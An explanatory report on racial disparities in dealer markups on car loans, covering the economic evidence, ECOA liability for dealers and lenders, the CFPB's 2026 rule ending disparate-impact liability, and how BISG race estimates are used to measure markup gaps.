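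Economists usually explain a gap like this in one of three ways. In taste-based discrimination, a dealer charges Black customers more because it dislikes them. In statistical discrimination, a dealer without that dislike uses race to guess at something it cannot see, such as how much a buyer knows about credit. A dealer may also charge Black buyers more because it expects other dealers to do the same, which leaves those buyers with worse alternatives. All three are generally illegal, but they call for different remedies. For example, teaching buyers about credit would do little to stop a dealer who charges Black customers more out of dislike.

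Lanning tested for prejudice using the economist Gary Becker's idea that buyers can avoid the most prejudiced dealers, so the price they pay should depend on the prejudice of the dealers they use rather than the average. If 20 percent of a state's residents are Black, and they deal with the least prejudiced 20 percent of dealers, the price depends on the dealer at the 20th percentile of prejudice. Lanning measured prejudice from answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, including answers about whether the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people. The racial gap in markup grew by 0.98 points for each one-unit rise in prejudice at that percentile. Average prejudice had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

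The result is weaker evidence of prejudice than the Chicago Fed article suggests when it calls it strong and direct. It compares only the 50 states and the District of Columbia. When Lanning added credit scores, the estimate fell to 0.85 and was no longer statistically significant. Adding the buy rate reduced it to 0.75, which was also not significant. The measure also rises automatically with the Black share of a state's population, because a larger share means a higher percentile, so it could pick up anything else that differs in those states, such as local dealers' pricing habits. It also describes the views of residents in general, not of finance managers.

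Lanning tested for statistical discrimination by checking whether dealers respond differently to the same good credit score depending on the buyer's race. Borrowers with scores of 720 or more paid smaller markups, and the gap between Black and white borrowers was about 0.04 points narrower among them. Lanning reads this as evidence against statistical discrimination, reasoning that a dealer who relied on race would give less weight to a Black buyer's good score. But Lanning's own theoretical discussion predicts the opposite. A good score should improve the dealer's view of a Black buyer more, because the dealer expected less to begin with. The narrower gap fits that prediction, so the test does not rule out statistical discrimination. At most, the small effect suggests that credit scores have little to do with the gap.

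If Black buyers paid higher markups because they had worse alternatives, the gap should be larger in states with many very prejudiced people and smaller in states with a larger Black population, where a dealer who turned Black buyers away would lose more business. Lanning found the reverse in both cases. This is evidence against the explanation, but it relies on state averages rather than the loan offers that individual buyers could have obtained.

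### Approvals, contract rates and defaults

Butler and colleagues used borrowers' reported race instead of estimating it. Mortgage lenders must report applicants' race to the federal government, and the researchers matched those reports to anonymous credit bureau files by year, location, loan amount and other details. The resulting panel covers about 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017. It includes only people who took out a mortgage on their own in a metropolitan area, so it excludes people who have never owned a home.

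The panel shows when someone applied for car loans and whether they opened one that year. Black and Hispanic applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to end up with a loan than white applicants with similar credit, income and location. Among subprime applicants the difference was 2.4 points. Butler and colleagues estimate that more than 80,000 Black and Hispanic applicants a year fail to get loans they would have received if they were white. The panel does not show individual refusals, so some of these applicants may have turned down offers. But Black and Hispanic applicants made slightly more applications in their unsuccessful searches than white applicants did, which suggests that they were not shopping less.

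The estimates for interest rates come from a smaller set of 25,697 loans made between 2011 and 2017. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 70 basis points more than comparable white borrowers, which cost them an average of $410 in present value. This gap is in contract rates, not markups, and the data include loans that borrowers got directly from banks, so the gap does not measure the dealer's contribution and is not comparable with Lanning's 21 basis points.

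The 70-basis-point gap may also reflect differences between cars. Credit bureau files do not describe the car, and lenders charge higher rates on used cars. Butler and colleagues controlled for the loan amount, which only roughly indicates the type of car. The gap was largest on the smallest loans, which are probably for used cars. It was 18 basis points for borrowers with good credit whose loans were large enough that the car was almost certainly new.

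Lenders might charge Black and Hispanic borrowers more because of risks that researchers cannot see, such as an insecure job. If so, these borrowers should default more often than white borrowers with the same credit file. Butler and colleagues counted a loan as defaulted if it was at least 90 days late at one of three year-end checks, or if the lender had repossessed the car. Across all borrowers, the difference in default rates was not statistically significant. Among subprime borrowers, Black and Hispanic borrowers were 2.3 percentage points less likely to default.

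Lower default among Black borrowers is strong evidence of a stricter standard because comparing average default rates usually understates discrimination. Suppose a lender accepts white applicants with up to a 20 percent chance of default but stops at 15 percent for Black applicants. If more of the Black applicants have weak credit, those it approves may still default more often on average. Finding fewer defaults despite this bias suggests that the lender did apply a stricter standard. The evidence is strongest for approvals and for the lender's price. The dealer bears almost no default risk, so a dealer who guesses that Black buyers will accept higher rates could charge them more without any difference in defaults. Default rates can rule out credit risk as the reason for a higher rate, but they cannot separate prejudice from a guess about what the buyer will pay. Butler and colleagues found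 that the gap was about as large among college-educated borrowers, which makes differences in financial knowledge a less likely explanation.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reports the opposite result from the same kind of test, an audit of an online lender's pricing that compared profits instead of defaults. If the lender had overcharged Black borrowers for their risk, their loans should have been more profitable than other borrowers' loans, but they were less profitable. The audit did not study dealer markups, but it shows that rate gaps at different lenders can have different causes.

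Butler and colleagues looked at the same applicants' credit card borrowing, where software makes most decisions. Card companies gave Black and Hispanic applicants as much new credit as white ones, so lenders in general did not regard them as worse risks, although card companies do not consider the car or the down payment. The researchers also compared car loans made before and after 2013, when the CFPB began pressing lenders over markups. The interest rate gap fell from 84 to 35 basis points, mostly in counties where nonbank lenders made the most car loans. If the extra interest had been needed to cover risk, lenders should have refused more Black and Hispanic applicants afterward, but these applicants did not find it harder to get loans.

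### The industry's objections

Baines and Courchane also found gaps in unadjusted average markups of 16.9 basis points for Black borrowers, 9.4 for Hispanic borrowers and 13.4 for Asian borrowers. They argue that most of this has innocent causes. Dealers may accept less on a car that has sat on the lot for months, or when one more sale would earn a bonus from the manufacturer, and lenders' records don't include these circumstances. They think the market's complexity and errors in estimating race largely explain the variation in markups.

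The best objection is that combining loans from different dealers can produce a racial gap even when each dealer charges all its customers the same markup. Suppose one dealer adds 200 basis points to every loan and another adds 150. Each makes 100 loans. Black buyers take 40 of the first dealer's loans and 10 of the second's, and white buyers take the rest. Black buyers then pay an average of 190 basis points and white buyers 170, a gap about the size of the one Lanning found. Cohen's Maryland result shows that this happens, since adjusting for the dealer removed much of the gap, but a gap of $246 remained. Lanning's main calculations do not compare buyers within the same dealership, so they do not answer the objection.

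They also found that, among buyers with weaker credit, those with the largest markups often had the lowest buy rates, and their contract rates were also among the lowest. A dealer that finds a cheap lender keeps some of the saving as markup, and the buyer still pays less than someone whose dealer found an expensive one. A gap in markups therefore does not always mean a gap in what buyers pay. Butler and colleagues' finding on contract rates partly addresses this problem because it covers the full price of the loan.

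Baines and Courchane's other main objection is that BISG misclassifies people. Lanning answers that it works better for car loans than for mortgages, because car buyers resemble the general population more closely. In the General Social Survey, 14.1 percent of all respondents were Black, compared with 12.5 percent of those who had recently bought a car from a dealer. Lanning also repeated the analysis 1,000 times, assigning each borrower a race at random according to the BISG probabilities, and got similar results, though the size of the estimates changed. Studies by Cohen and by Butler and colleagues used recorded race and found gaps in the same direction.

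AFSA recommends excluding loans with no markup. That would automatically remove much of the gap, because part of the gap is that white borrowers are more likely to pay no markup. AFSA has a stronger argument that the data are old. Lanning's loan data end in 2013, before the CFPB's campaign had much effect, and Butler and colleagues' data end in 2017.

### If software suggested the markup

Many of these disputes exist because nobody records why a manager chose a particular markup. Software at the dealer's desk could change that. It could compare the buy rates and caps in the lenders' replies, then suggest a lender, a contract rate and a monthly payment for the manager to accept or change. The records in these studies do not show whether any dealer used such a tool, so we cannot tell from them whether it would narrow or widen the gap in markups.

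The tool's main benefit would be to replace a guess with a rule that someone can test. A dealer could run the same buyer through the tool twice, changing only the address, and see whether the suggested markup changed. The dealer could also compare the suggestions with the rates buyers signed for. If the suggestions were similar across racial groups but the final rates were not, the gap would come from the managers' changes. If the suggestions already differed, the dealer would have to look at the tool's inputs.

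A tool designed only to maximize the dealer's income would follow the same logic as Lanning's model, but with a better estimate of each buyer's limit. If its developer trained it on past sales, it would learn which buyers had accepted large markups, most of them without knowing it. Address or credit history could then serve as a proxy for race, and the tool could charge larger markups even to buyers whom a fair-minded manager would have charged less.

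A lender sees only the contracts it buys, so no single lender could check how a tool treated all of a dealer's customers. The dealer could do this if it kept each of the tool's suggestions along with the lenders' offers and the manager's changes.

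## Who is liable for discrimination, and for which kind

The lender's buy rate and the dealer's markup are combined in one contract rate, but ECOA treats them as separate decisions. A business is liable only if it counts as a creditor for the decision the buyer is challenging. Since July 2026, the CFPB's rules have also limited liability to intentional discrimination.

### Who counts as a creditor

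Regulation B has two versions. The Federal Reserve wrote the original, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave most of the rulemaking to the newly created CFPB but left the Federal Reserve in charge of the rules for most car dealers. Banks and finance companies therefore follow the CFPB's version, and most dealers follow the Federal Reserve's.

The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines a creditor as anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, "including setting the terms of the credit." An assignee, a business that takes over the contract, is also a creditor if it participates in that way. The CFPB's version, which the legal database Lexaris reprints, has the same wording.

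A dealer that chooses a markup is setting the terms of the credit, so it is a creditor. This was less clear before the Federal Reserve revised the rule in 2003, because the older wording covered only the decision whether to extend credit. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the official commentary on the definitions, even a dealer that only takes applications and refers them to lenders may not discriminate, or discourage people from applying, on a prohibited basis. For example, a dealer could break the law by sending Black buyers' applications only to subprime lenders, even if it had no part in setting the rate.

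The lender in a typical deal is an assignee, because the dealer signs the contract first. Under the commentary, an assignee or potential purchaser may be a creditor if it influences the credit decision by indicating whether it will buy the contract, which a lender does every time its software responds to a dealer. The lender also sets the buy rate. It is almost certainly a creditor for both decisions, and it is liable for discrimination in them whatever the dealer did.

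### Whether the lender answers for the markup

Lenders and their critics disagree about who is liable for a discriminatory markup. Lenders can argue that the violation is the dealer's, because the dealer chooses the markup after the lender has quoted a rate, and the lender has never met the buyer and has no record of the buyer's race. Under Regulation B, a business does not count as a creditor for another creditor's violation, and so is not liable for it, unless it "knew or had reasonable notice" of the act, policy or practice before it became involved in the transaction.

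The opposing view is that the lender helps set the markup. The lender sets the rate before markup, caps the markup, decides the dealer's share, and buys the contract at the resulting rate, which looks like setting the terms of the credit. The CFPB took this position in a 2013 bulletin. Congress voided the bulletin in 2018 but left the definition of a creditor unchanged.

The second view is the better reading of the definition, but it does not make the lender liable for everything a dealer does. The limit on liability for another creditor's acts does not protect the lender if the buyer challenges the lender's own policy of letting dealers add any markup below a cap. If the buyer instead challenges one dealer's habit of charging Black customers more, the lender is liable only if it had notice of that habit.

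Suppose a lender buys 400 contracts a year from one dealer. In March, its compliance staff find that the dealer's Black customers pay an average markup of 160 basis points, while white customers with similar credit pay 110. The lender could hardly deny having notice when it buys the dealer's contracts in April, but it could say it did not know when it bought contracts in January. A car buyer might reply that the lender already had the markup records and would have seen the pattern if it had looked. The CFPB's commentary on the definition of "creditor" does not explain how much a lender must investigate, so a court would have to decide.

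### How disparate impact worked until 2026

A buyer who challenged the lender's own markup policy usually relied on disparate impact, because the policy was the same for everyone. The old commentary to Regulation B called this the "effects test". A neutral practice with a discriminatory effect was still legal if it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably achieve as well by less harmful means. Courts took the method from employment law, including the order of proof:

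1. The plaintiff identifies a practice and shows that it has a disproportionately bad effect on a protected group.
2. The creditor shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the need as well.

A hypothetical lender refuses anyone with less than two years of credit history. It refuses 300 of every 1,000 Hispanic applicants and 180 of every 1,000 white ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. The lender could defend the rule with records showing that people with short histories default more often. A plaintiff might then show that accepting a year of on-time rent payments instead would reduce refusals to 220 and 160 per 1,000 without raising defaults. The gap would fall to 6 points, and the lender would have trouble defending the old rule.

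The plaintiff's evidence was a racial gap in average markups, like those Cohen and Lanning measured. Lenders could answer that part of the gap came from which dealers the buyers had used. They could also say that they needed to pay dealers for arranging loans and would lose business if they stopped paying a share of the markup, as Nissan's finance company did in 1992. A plaintiff could propose a lower cap instead, without having to prove that any finance manager intended to discriminate. The gap at Ford's finance company fell by more than half after it introduced one.

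Supporters of the test point out that many old barriers to credit did not mention sex or race. The Lawyers' Committee (2025), a civil rights group, gave examples in its comments to the CFPB. Creditors once required applicants to have a telephone listing in their own name, when married couples customarily used the husband's. They discounted part-time income, which women were more likely to have. They rejected women for lacking a credit history, although bureaus typically kept a couple's history under the husband's name. A woman would have struggled to prove that any of these rules was intentional discrimination.

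### The 2026 rule

Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which President Trump signed in April 2025, declares a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the National Law Review, it also tells federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing any law to the extent that it includes such liability. An executive order cannot amend ECOA, and it does not stop a private person from suing.

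The CFPB then changed Regulation B. It published its proposal, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), on November 13, 2025, and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged and published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21. The law firm Venable called it the most significant change in the regulation's history in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

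The CFPB's rule removed the sentence that had recognized the effects test and added one stating that the act does not provide for it. Under the rewritten commentary, the act now covers neutral practices only if their criteria work as proxies for a protected trait and were "designed or applied" with the intention of helping or harming people because of that trait. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

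These amendments apply only to the CFPB's version of Regulation B. The Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into its own version in 1977, and the CFPB could not remove it. The lender and the dealer on the same loan can therefore be under regulations that differ on whether disparate impact counts as discrimination. Some commenters asked the two agencies to coordinate on dealers, and the CFPB replied that it was available for consultation. The difference may not last, because both regulations implement ECOA, and a court that found no disparate-impact liability under the act would find none for dealers either.

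### Does the statute cover effects?

ECOA makes it unlawful for a creditor "to discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and the other prohibited bases. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that covers disparate impact, but it has ruled on the question for several similar laws. The CFPB's argument rests largely on comparing ECOA's wording with theirs.

| Provision | Key wording | Disparate-impact claims? |
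|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, § 703(a)(2), employment | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (*Griggs*, 1971) |
| Age discrimination act, § 4(a)(2), employment | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (*Smith*, 2005) |
| Age discrimination act, § 4(a)(1), employment | "otherwise discriminate" | No (*Smith*, 2005) |
| Fair Housing Act, § 804(a), sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
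| Fair Housing Act, § 805(a), home loans | "to discriminate" | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| ECOA, § 701(a), credit | "to discriminate" | Not decided |

In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court looked for wording about the consequences of an action, not only the intent behind it. Phrases such as "otherwise make unavailable" describe consequences, and ECOA has none. From this, the CFPB concludes that Congress banned only intentional discrimination in credit. Lenders had argued this for years. In a letter, AFSA (2018) cited a legal paper that made the same comparison between ECOA and other statutes.

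The home-loan provision of the Fair Housing Act is the difficulty for this argument, because it covers lending and has no wording about consequences, yet the Court still allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation and relied on *Harris*, a 1979 school-aid case about a statute that combined a plain ban on discrimination with wording about effects. The Fair Housing Act also exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions instead allow conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a scoring system.

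Consumer advocates, including the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025), argue that ECOA's text, history and purpose all support disparate-impact claims. One textual argument that some commenters based on *Griggs* is weak. They said Congress, which wrote ECOA three years after that decision, borrowed the phrase "on the basis of" from it to include discriminatory effects. But as the CFPB points out, the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" without any apparent distinction.

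Commenters also cited the section on punitive damages, under which courts consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional", and reasoned that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The CFPB answers that the phrase may refer to degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that a creditor can also violate ECOA by forgetting to send a required notice, so the phrase would have a use even if discrimination always required intent.

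The legislative history is better evidence for the rule's opponents. When Congress added race to ECOA in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and should use *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers a committee report insufficient when the statute's text does not mention effects. Some supporters of the rule also objected that the report came two years after Congress wrote the ban, but Congress reenacted the whole statute in 1976 and only then made race a prohibited basis. For most car-loan cases, the report therefore dates from the same year as the relevant ban. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, although a failed bill is poor evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

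Lower courts have mostly accepted disparate-impact claims without examining the statute's text closely. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed them in 1982. The Fifth Circuit did so in 1987, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision on other grounds. The Sixth and D.C. Circuits only assumed that such claims were possible.

The CFPB is also concerned, on policy grounds, that disparate-impact liability could lead lenders to consider race to avoid disparities, which could itself be discrimination, or to give up useful new products. Opponents answered that the proposal offered no examples of lenders doing this. The CFPB's legal argument does not depend on that dispute. Under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges must determine a statute's best meaning themselves and need not defer to the agency's 1977 or 2026 reading.

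### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB over its final Regulation B rule in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026. The consultancies have a commercial interest because they advise on fair lending. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to ECOA and beyond the agency's authority, and that the CFPB did not follow the required procedures. They also dispute the appointment of the acting director, Russell Vought, who signed the rule.

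The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to block the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. It predicts that the loser will appeal and the case will reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither court had ruled on the rule by early December 2026.

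In the meantime, a borrower can still sue a lender and argue that the statute itself allows disparate-impact claims. The argument is easiest to make in the western states, where the 1982 decision is precedent. If the borrower won on that point, the lender would still have a defense, because ECOA protects a creditor that acts in good faith in line with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

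### What disparate treatment still covers

The 2026 rule does not permit a creditor to treat an applicant worse because of race. Intentional discrimination does not require dislike, so the ban covers a finance manager who charges Hispanic buyers more on the assumption that they know less about credit.

A lender may not use race as an input to its scoring model, even if race would improve the predictions. Under the CFPB's commentary, age is the only prohibited basis a scoring system may include, and only if the system is statistically sound and does not count age against applicants 62 or older. A lender may consider immigration status, but may not refuse applicants because they come from a particular country. The ban also covers the protected characteristics of people the applicant associates with, so a dealer may not charge a white buyer more because the buyer's spouse is Black.

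The new commentary also covers a neutral input that someone chose for its link to race. If a developer removed race from a model and added ZIP code to recover the same information, the lender would be liable for disparate treatment. Proving the developer's purpose would usually require emails, development notes or a witness, because a developer might include ZIP code for many other reasons.

Staff decisions made alongside the model are another source of evidence. The commentary notes that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, but that disparate treatment could occur when a lender combines a score with individual discretion. For example, an analyst might approve exceptions to the loan-to-value limit for white applicants but refuse them for similar Black applicants.

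Discrimination is harder to prove when the evidence is a difference in markups between similar buyers. For example, two buyers might come to the same dealer in the same week with the same credit score and a 7 percent buy rate from the same lender, but the white buyer pays a markup of 50 basis points and the Black buyer pays 200. The dealer would be expected to explain the difference, and might say that the white buyer had an offer from a credit union. With only two buyers, that could well be true. A consistent pattern over several hundred contracts at one dealership would be stronger evidence. Average gaps across thousands of dealers have supported disparate-impact claims against lenders, but they do not show that any particular manager considered race.

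Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone can never prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined, saying courts are better placed to judge what evidence is enough. One industry commenter accepted that some evidence from a disparate-impact claim could be useful in a disparate-treatment case.

A remark can be stronger evidence of discrimination than statistics. In the final rule, the CFPB cites *Venters v. City of Delphi*, a 1997 employment case in which an appeals court held that remarks can be direct evidence of discrimination even if they fall short of an admission. If a finance manager told a colleague that Hispanic customers never ask about the rate, and then gave one the maximum markup, the remark would be evidence of that kind. A remark to a customer may also violate the separate ban on discouraging applicants. The CFPB gives the example of telling a retired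 applicant not to bother applying.

Proving that a dealer discriminated does not automatically make the lender liable. Because the CFPB's regulation no longer recognizes disparate impact, a borrower who wants to hold a lender liable for a markup must generally show that the lender itself intended to discriminate or had notice of the dealer's conduct. A lender that monitors its dealers closely is more likely to have notice, but it is also better able to stop buying the affected contracts.

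### Intent when the model found the pattern

Machine learning complicates the question of intent because a model may use a pattern that nobody chose. Suppose a lender trains boosted trees on a thousand inputs to predict default. The trees combine ZIP code, type of employer and length of credit history in a way that closely tracks whether an applicant is Black, and the model assigns Black applicants higher buy rates. The developers never looked at race and wanted only accurate predictions.

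The pattern in this model could be a proxy for race, but the CFPB's new commentary also requires an intent to discriminate, which the developers did not have. American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* likewise interprets the rule to mean that lenders could not be penalized at the federal level for unintentional discrimination by their algorithms.

Commenters told the CFPB that disparate impact mattered most where intent is hard to establish, and named AI-driven credit models and indirect auto lending as examples. The CFPB replied that ECOA would still cover proxies and pretexts, and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit. It called the remaining gap in liability "a choice of Congress". That description holds only if courts accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

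The case is harder if the lender's staff test the model, find that the combination mainly separates Black applicants from white ones, and leave it in place. The commentary covers criteria that a lender has "applied" with a discriminatory intention, as well as those it designed that way, so it might also cover keeping the model. But in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent requires acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Lenders would rely on that distinction to argue that knowing about the effect does not prove intent.

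The lender would then have an ordinary business reason to keep the combination if it helps to predict default. If removing it would leave the predictions just as accurate, the lender has no obvious reason to keep it, and a jury might infer a discriminatory one. The CFPB did not discuss this situation in the final rule.

The uncertainty gives lenders a reason not to test their models for racial patterns, because a lender that never tests cannot have knowingly kept such a pattern. Commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It refused, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also warned that lenders who adjust their policies to even out results by race may be treating people differently because of race. A lender that replaces a model with a less discriminatory alternative would argue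 that the new model scores every applicant in the same way, but the CFPB did not say whether it would accept that argument.

Some auto lenders will test for disparate impact anyway, mainly because of state law. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, but it does not apply to car loans. New Jersey, for instance, has a new disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders sued to block in September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

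## Measuring disparities when lenders do not record race

To check whether Black buyers pay larger markups than white buyers, a lender has to know which of its borrowers are Black, and auto lenders usually do not know. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (July 2026), a guide for its examiners, lists race, color, religion, national origin and sex as information that creditors generally may not request or collect. Mortgage lenders, which must report applicants' race, are the main exception.

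An auto lender may also ask about race as part of a self-test, a study it runs specifically to check its own compliance, but Baines and Courchane say in *Compliance in the Indirect Automotive Market* that banks and finance companies rarely do this. Agencies and applicants cannot use the results against the lender if it corrects any likely violation. This privilege covers only information that the lender could not have derived from its existing loan files, so a lender that estimates race from the names and addresses on its contracts probably gets no protection for what it finds, although this method costs far less than surveying borrowers.

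### Estimating race from a name and an address

Analysts used to rely on either the name or the address. The Federal Reserve, for example, identified Hispanic car buyers with a Census Bureau list of Spanish surnames. BISG combines the two. Health researchers developed the method, and the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the agency applied it to car loans and other credit. The formula is

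p(r | surname, place) ∝ p(r | surname) × p(place | r)

Here p(r | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and p(place | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in that place. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the analyst divides each group's product by the sum of the products for all groups.

The CFPB's example is a person named Smith who lives in California:

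| Group | Smiths in this group | Group's US adults who live in California | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.83% |

For the Black row, 0.2222 × 0.0603 is 0.0134. The six products add up to 0.0806, and 0.0134 is 16.6 percent of that.

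A state is too large to predict one person's race well, so the CFPB used the census block group, a unit of a few hundred to a few thousand people. Suppose Smith's block group has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 are Black, 350 white and 50 Hispanic. The block group then contains about 21.8 of every million Black adults in the country and about 2.2 of every million white adults. Multiplying each group's rate by its share of people with the surname Smith gives 4.85 for Black, 1.63 for white and 0.02 for Hispanic. The probability that this Smith is Black is 4.85 ÷ 6.51, or 75 percent.

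The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other violate that assumption. The CFPB needed a usable address and a surname shared by at least 100 people in the 2000 census. It excluded borrowers who lacked either, about 12 percent of the applications in its own test.

### Probabilities or a cutoff

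If a borrower named Smith has an estimated 75 percent probability of being Black, an analyst can use that probability directly or sort borrowers into groups with a cutoff. With an 80 percent cutoff, the analyst would not count Smith as Black.

The CFPB compared the two approaches on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which it knew the race the applicants had reported.

| | Hispanic | Black |
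|---|---|---|
| Applicants reported in the group | 11,073 | 11,871 |
| Sum of the BISG probabilities | 11,516 | 14,262 |
| Applicants at or above the 80% cutoff | 8,314 | 5,210 |
| Of those, reported in the group | 7,230 | 4,630 |

At the 80 percent cutoff, BISG identified 65 percent of the Hispanic applicants but only 39 percent of the Black ones. Hispanic surnames are distinctive, but many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among white Americans, and BISG gives them a probability of 80 percent or more only if they live in heavily Black neighborhoods. The Black borrowers who pass the cutoff are therefore not representative of Black borrowers overall. Baines and Courchane found that BISG identified Black and Hispanic borrowers less accurately as income and credit scores rose. *STRATA* (2025) cites Argyle and Barber's similar finding that the method often classifies minority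 residents of affluent neighborhoods as white.

Adding up the probabilities avoids the undercount, but it overstated the number of Black applicants by 20 percent. The CFPB thinks this probably happened because the formula relies on data about the general population, which has a smaller share of white people than mortgage applicants do.

### From probabilities to a markup gap

The CFPB used the probabilities directly in a regression:

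markup = a + b₁ × p(Black) + b₂ × p(Hispanic) + b₃ × p(Asian) + … + error

White borrowers are the group left out, so *a* estimates their average markup and b₁ estimates how much more Black borrowers pay.

Suppose Black buyers pay an average of 120 basis points and white buyers pay 100, whatever their names and wherever they live. A lender has 1,000 borrowers with an 80 percent probability of being Black and 1,000 with a 10 percent probability, and all the others are white. If the probabilities are right, 800 of the high-probability borrowers are Black, and their average markup is 116 points. Among the low-probability borrowers, 100 are Black and the average is 102. The true gap is 20 points, but three common methods give three answers:

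| Method | Calculation | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the probabilities | (116 − 102) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) | 20 points |
| 80% cutoff | 116 − 102 | 14 points |
| Averages weighted by probability | 114.4 − 104.5 | 9.9 points |

The cutoff places 200 white borrowers in the Black group and 100 Black borrowers in the white group, which pulls the two averages closer together. Weighted averages do worse because they count every borrower partly in both groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows more generally that when analysts assign each person to one race, each group's estimate becomes a mixture of the true figures for several groups. This tends to shrink the gaps even if most of the assignments are correct.

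The regression recovers the true gap only if the race probabilities are correct for the lender's own applicants and names and addresses are related to the outcome only through race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) sets out these conditions for loan approvals. In car lending, the condition on addresses is doubtful because a buyer's address affects which dealer the buyer uses.

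Suppose that the dealers who serve the high-probability borrowers add another 10 points to every loan, whatever the buyer's race. Black buyers still pay 20 points more than white buyers in the same place. The difference between the two groups' overall averages is now 27 points, because a larger share of Black buyers use the more expensive dealers. The regression estimates a gap of 34 points, larger than either figure. Fisher and colleagues cite a similar result from a simulation by Pace, in which the regression was accurate when a fee depended on race but biased when the fee depended on the median income of the applicant's neighborhood.

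Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from the surname alone when location affects the outcome. This removes the bias from using addresses but makes the estimate less precise, especially for Black borrowers. In the CFPB's test, the correlation between the estimated probability of being Black and reported race was 0.70 with BISG and 0.40 with surnames only.

### What to hold constant

Analysts usually start by comparing the share of each group's loans that carry any markup and each group's average markup. They then add controls in a regression to compare borrowers who are alike in other ways.

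The CFPB's examiners analyzed the buy rate and the markup separately, according to its *Supervisory Highlights* (2014). For the buy rate, they typically controlled for credit score, debt-to-income ratio, the car, the amount financed, the down payment and the length of the loan, because lenders set rates on those factors. For the markup, unless the lender could show a legitimate business need, they generally did not control for credit risk, because the buy rate already included it. Baines and Courchane object that dealers bear some credit risk. A lender may take back the dealer's reserve if the borrower defaults in the first few months, and under some agreements the dealer is exposed for the life of the contract.

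The CFPB's approach is the better starting point for most loans, because a few months' exposure cannot justify a large markup on a six-year loan. Controlling for the credit tier can also hide discrimination. For example, Nissan's dealers moved Black customers into the tier with the higher markup cap more often than white customers, and controlling for the tier would have hidden that discrimination.

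Leaving out a control can also hide a gap. Suppose a lender caps markup at 250 basis points on loans of 60 months or less and at 200 on longer ones. If Black buyers take long loans more often than white buyers, the lower cap reduces their average markup, and they could appear to pay the same as white buyers while paying more at every loan length.

In the 2012 and 2013 contracts that Baines and Courchane studied, the average markup was also higher on used cars (132 basis points) than on new ones (110). If Black buyers are more likely to buy used cars, controlling for whether the car is new or used would reduce the gap. Whether the regression should include that control depends on whether used-car loans cost dealers more to arrange or dealers simply charge more for them.

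### A gap at the lender but at neither dealer

Whether to control for the dealer is often the choice with the largest effect on the measured disparity. For example, suppose a lender buys 1,000 contracts from two dealers, each of which charges all its customers a single markup. Everyone's race is known, so BISG is not needed.

| | City dealer | Suburban dealer | Lender's whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
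| Loans to Black buyers | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Loans to white buyers | 180 | 630 | 810 |
| Average markup, Black buyers | 180 points | 80 points | 143 points |
| Average markup, white buyers | 180 points | 80 points | 102 points |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 41 points |

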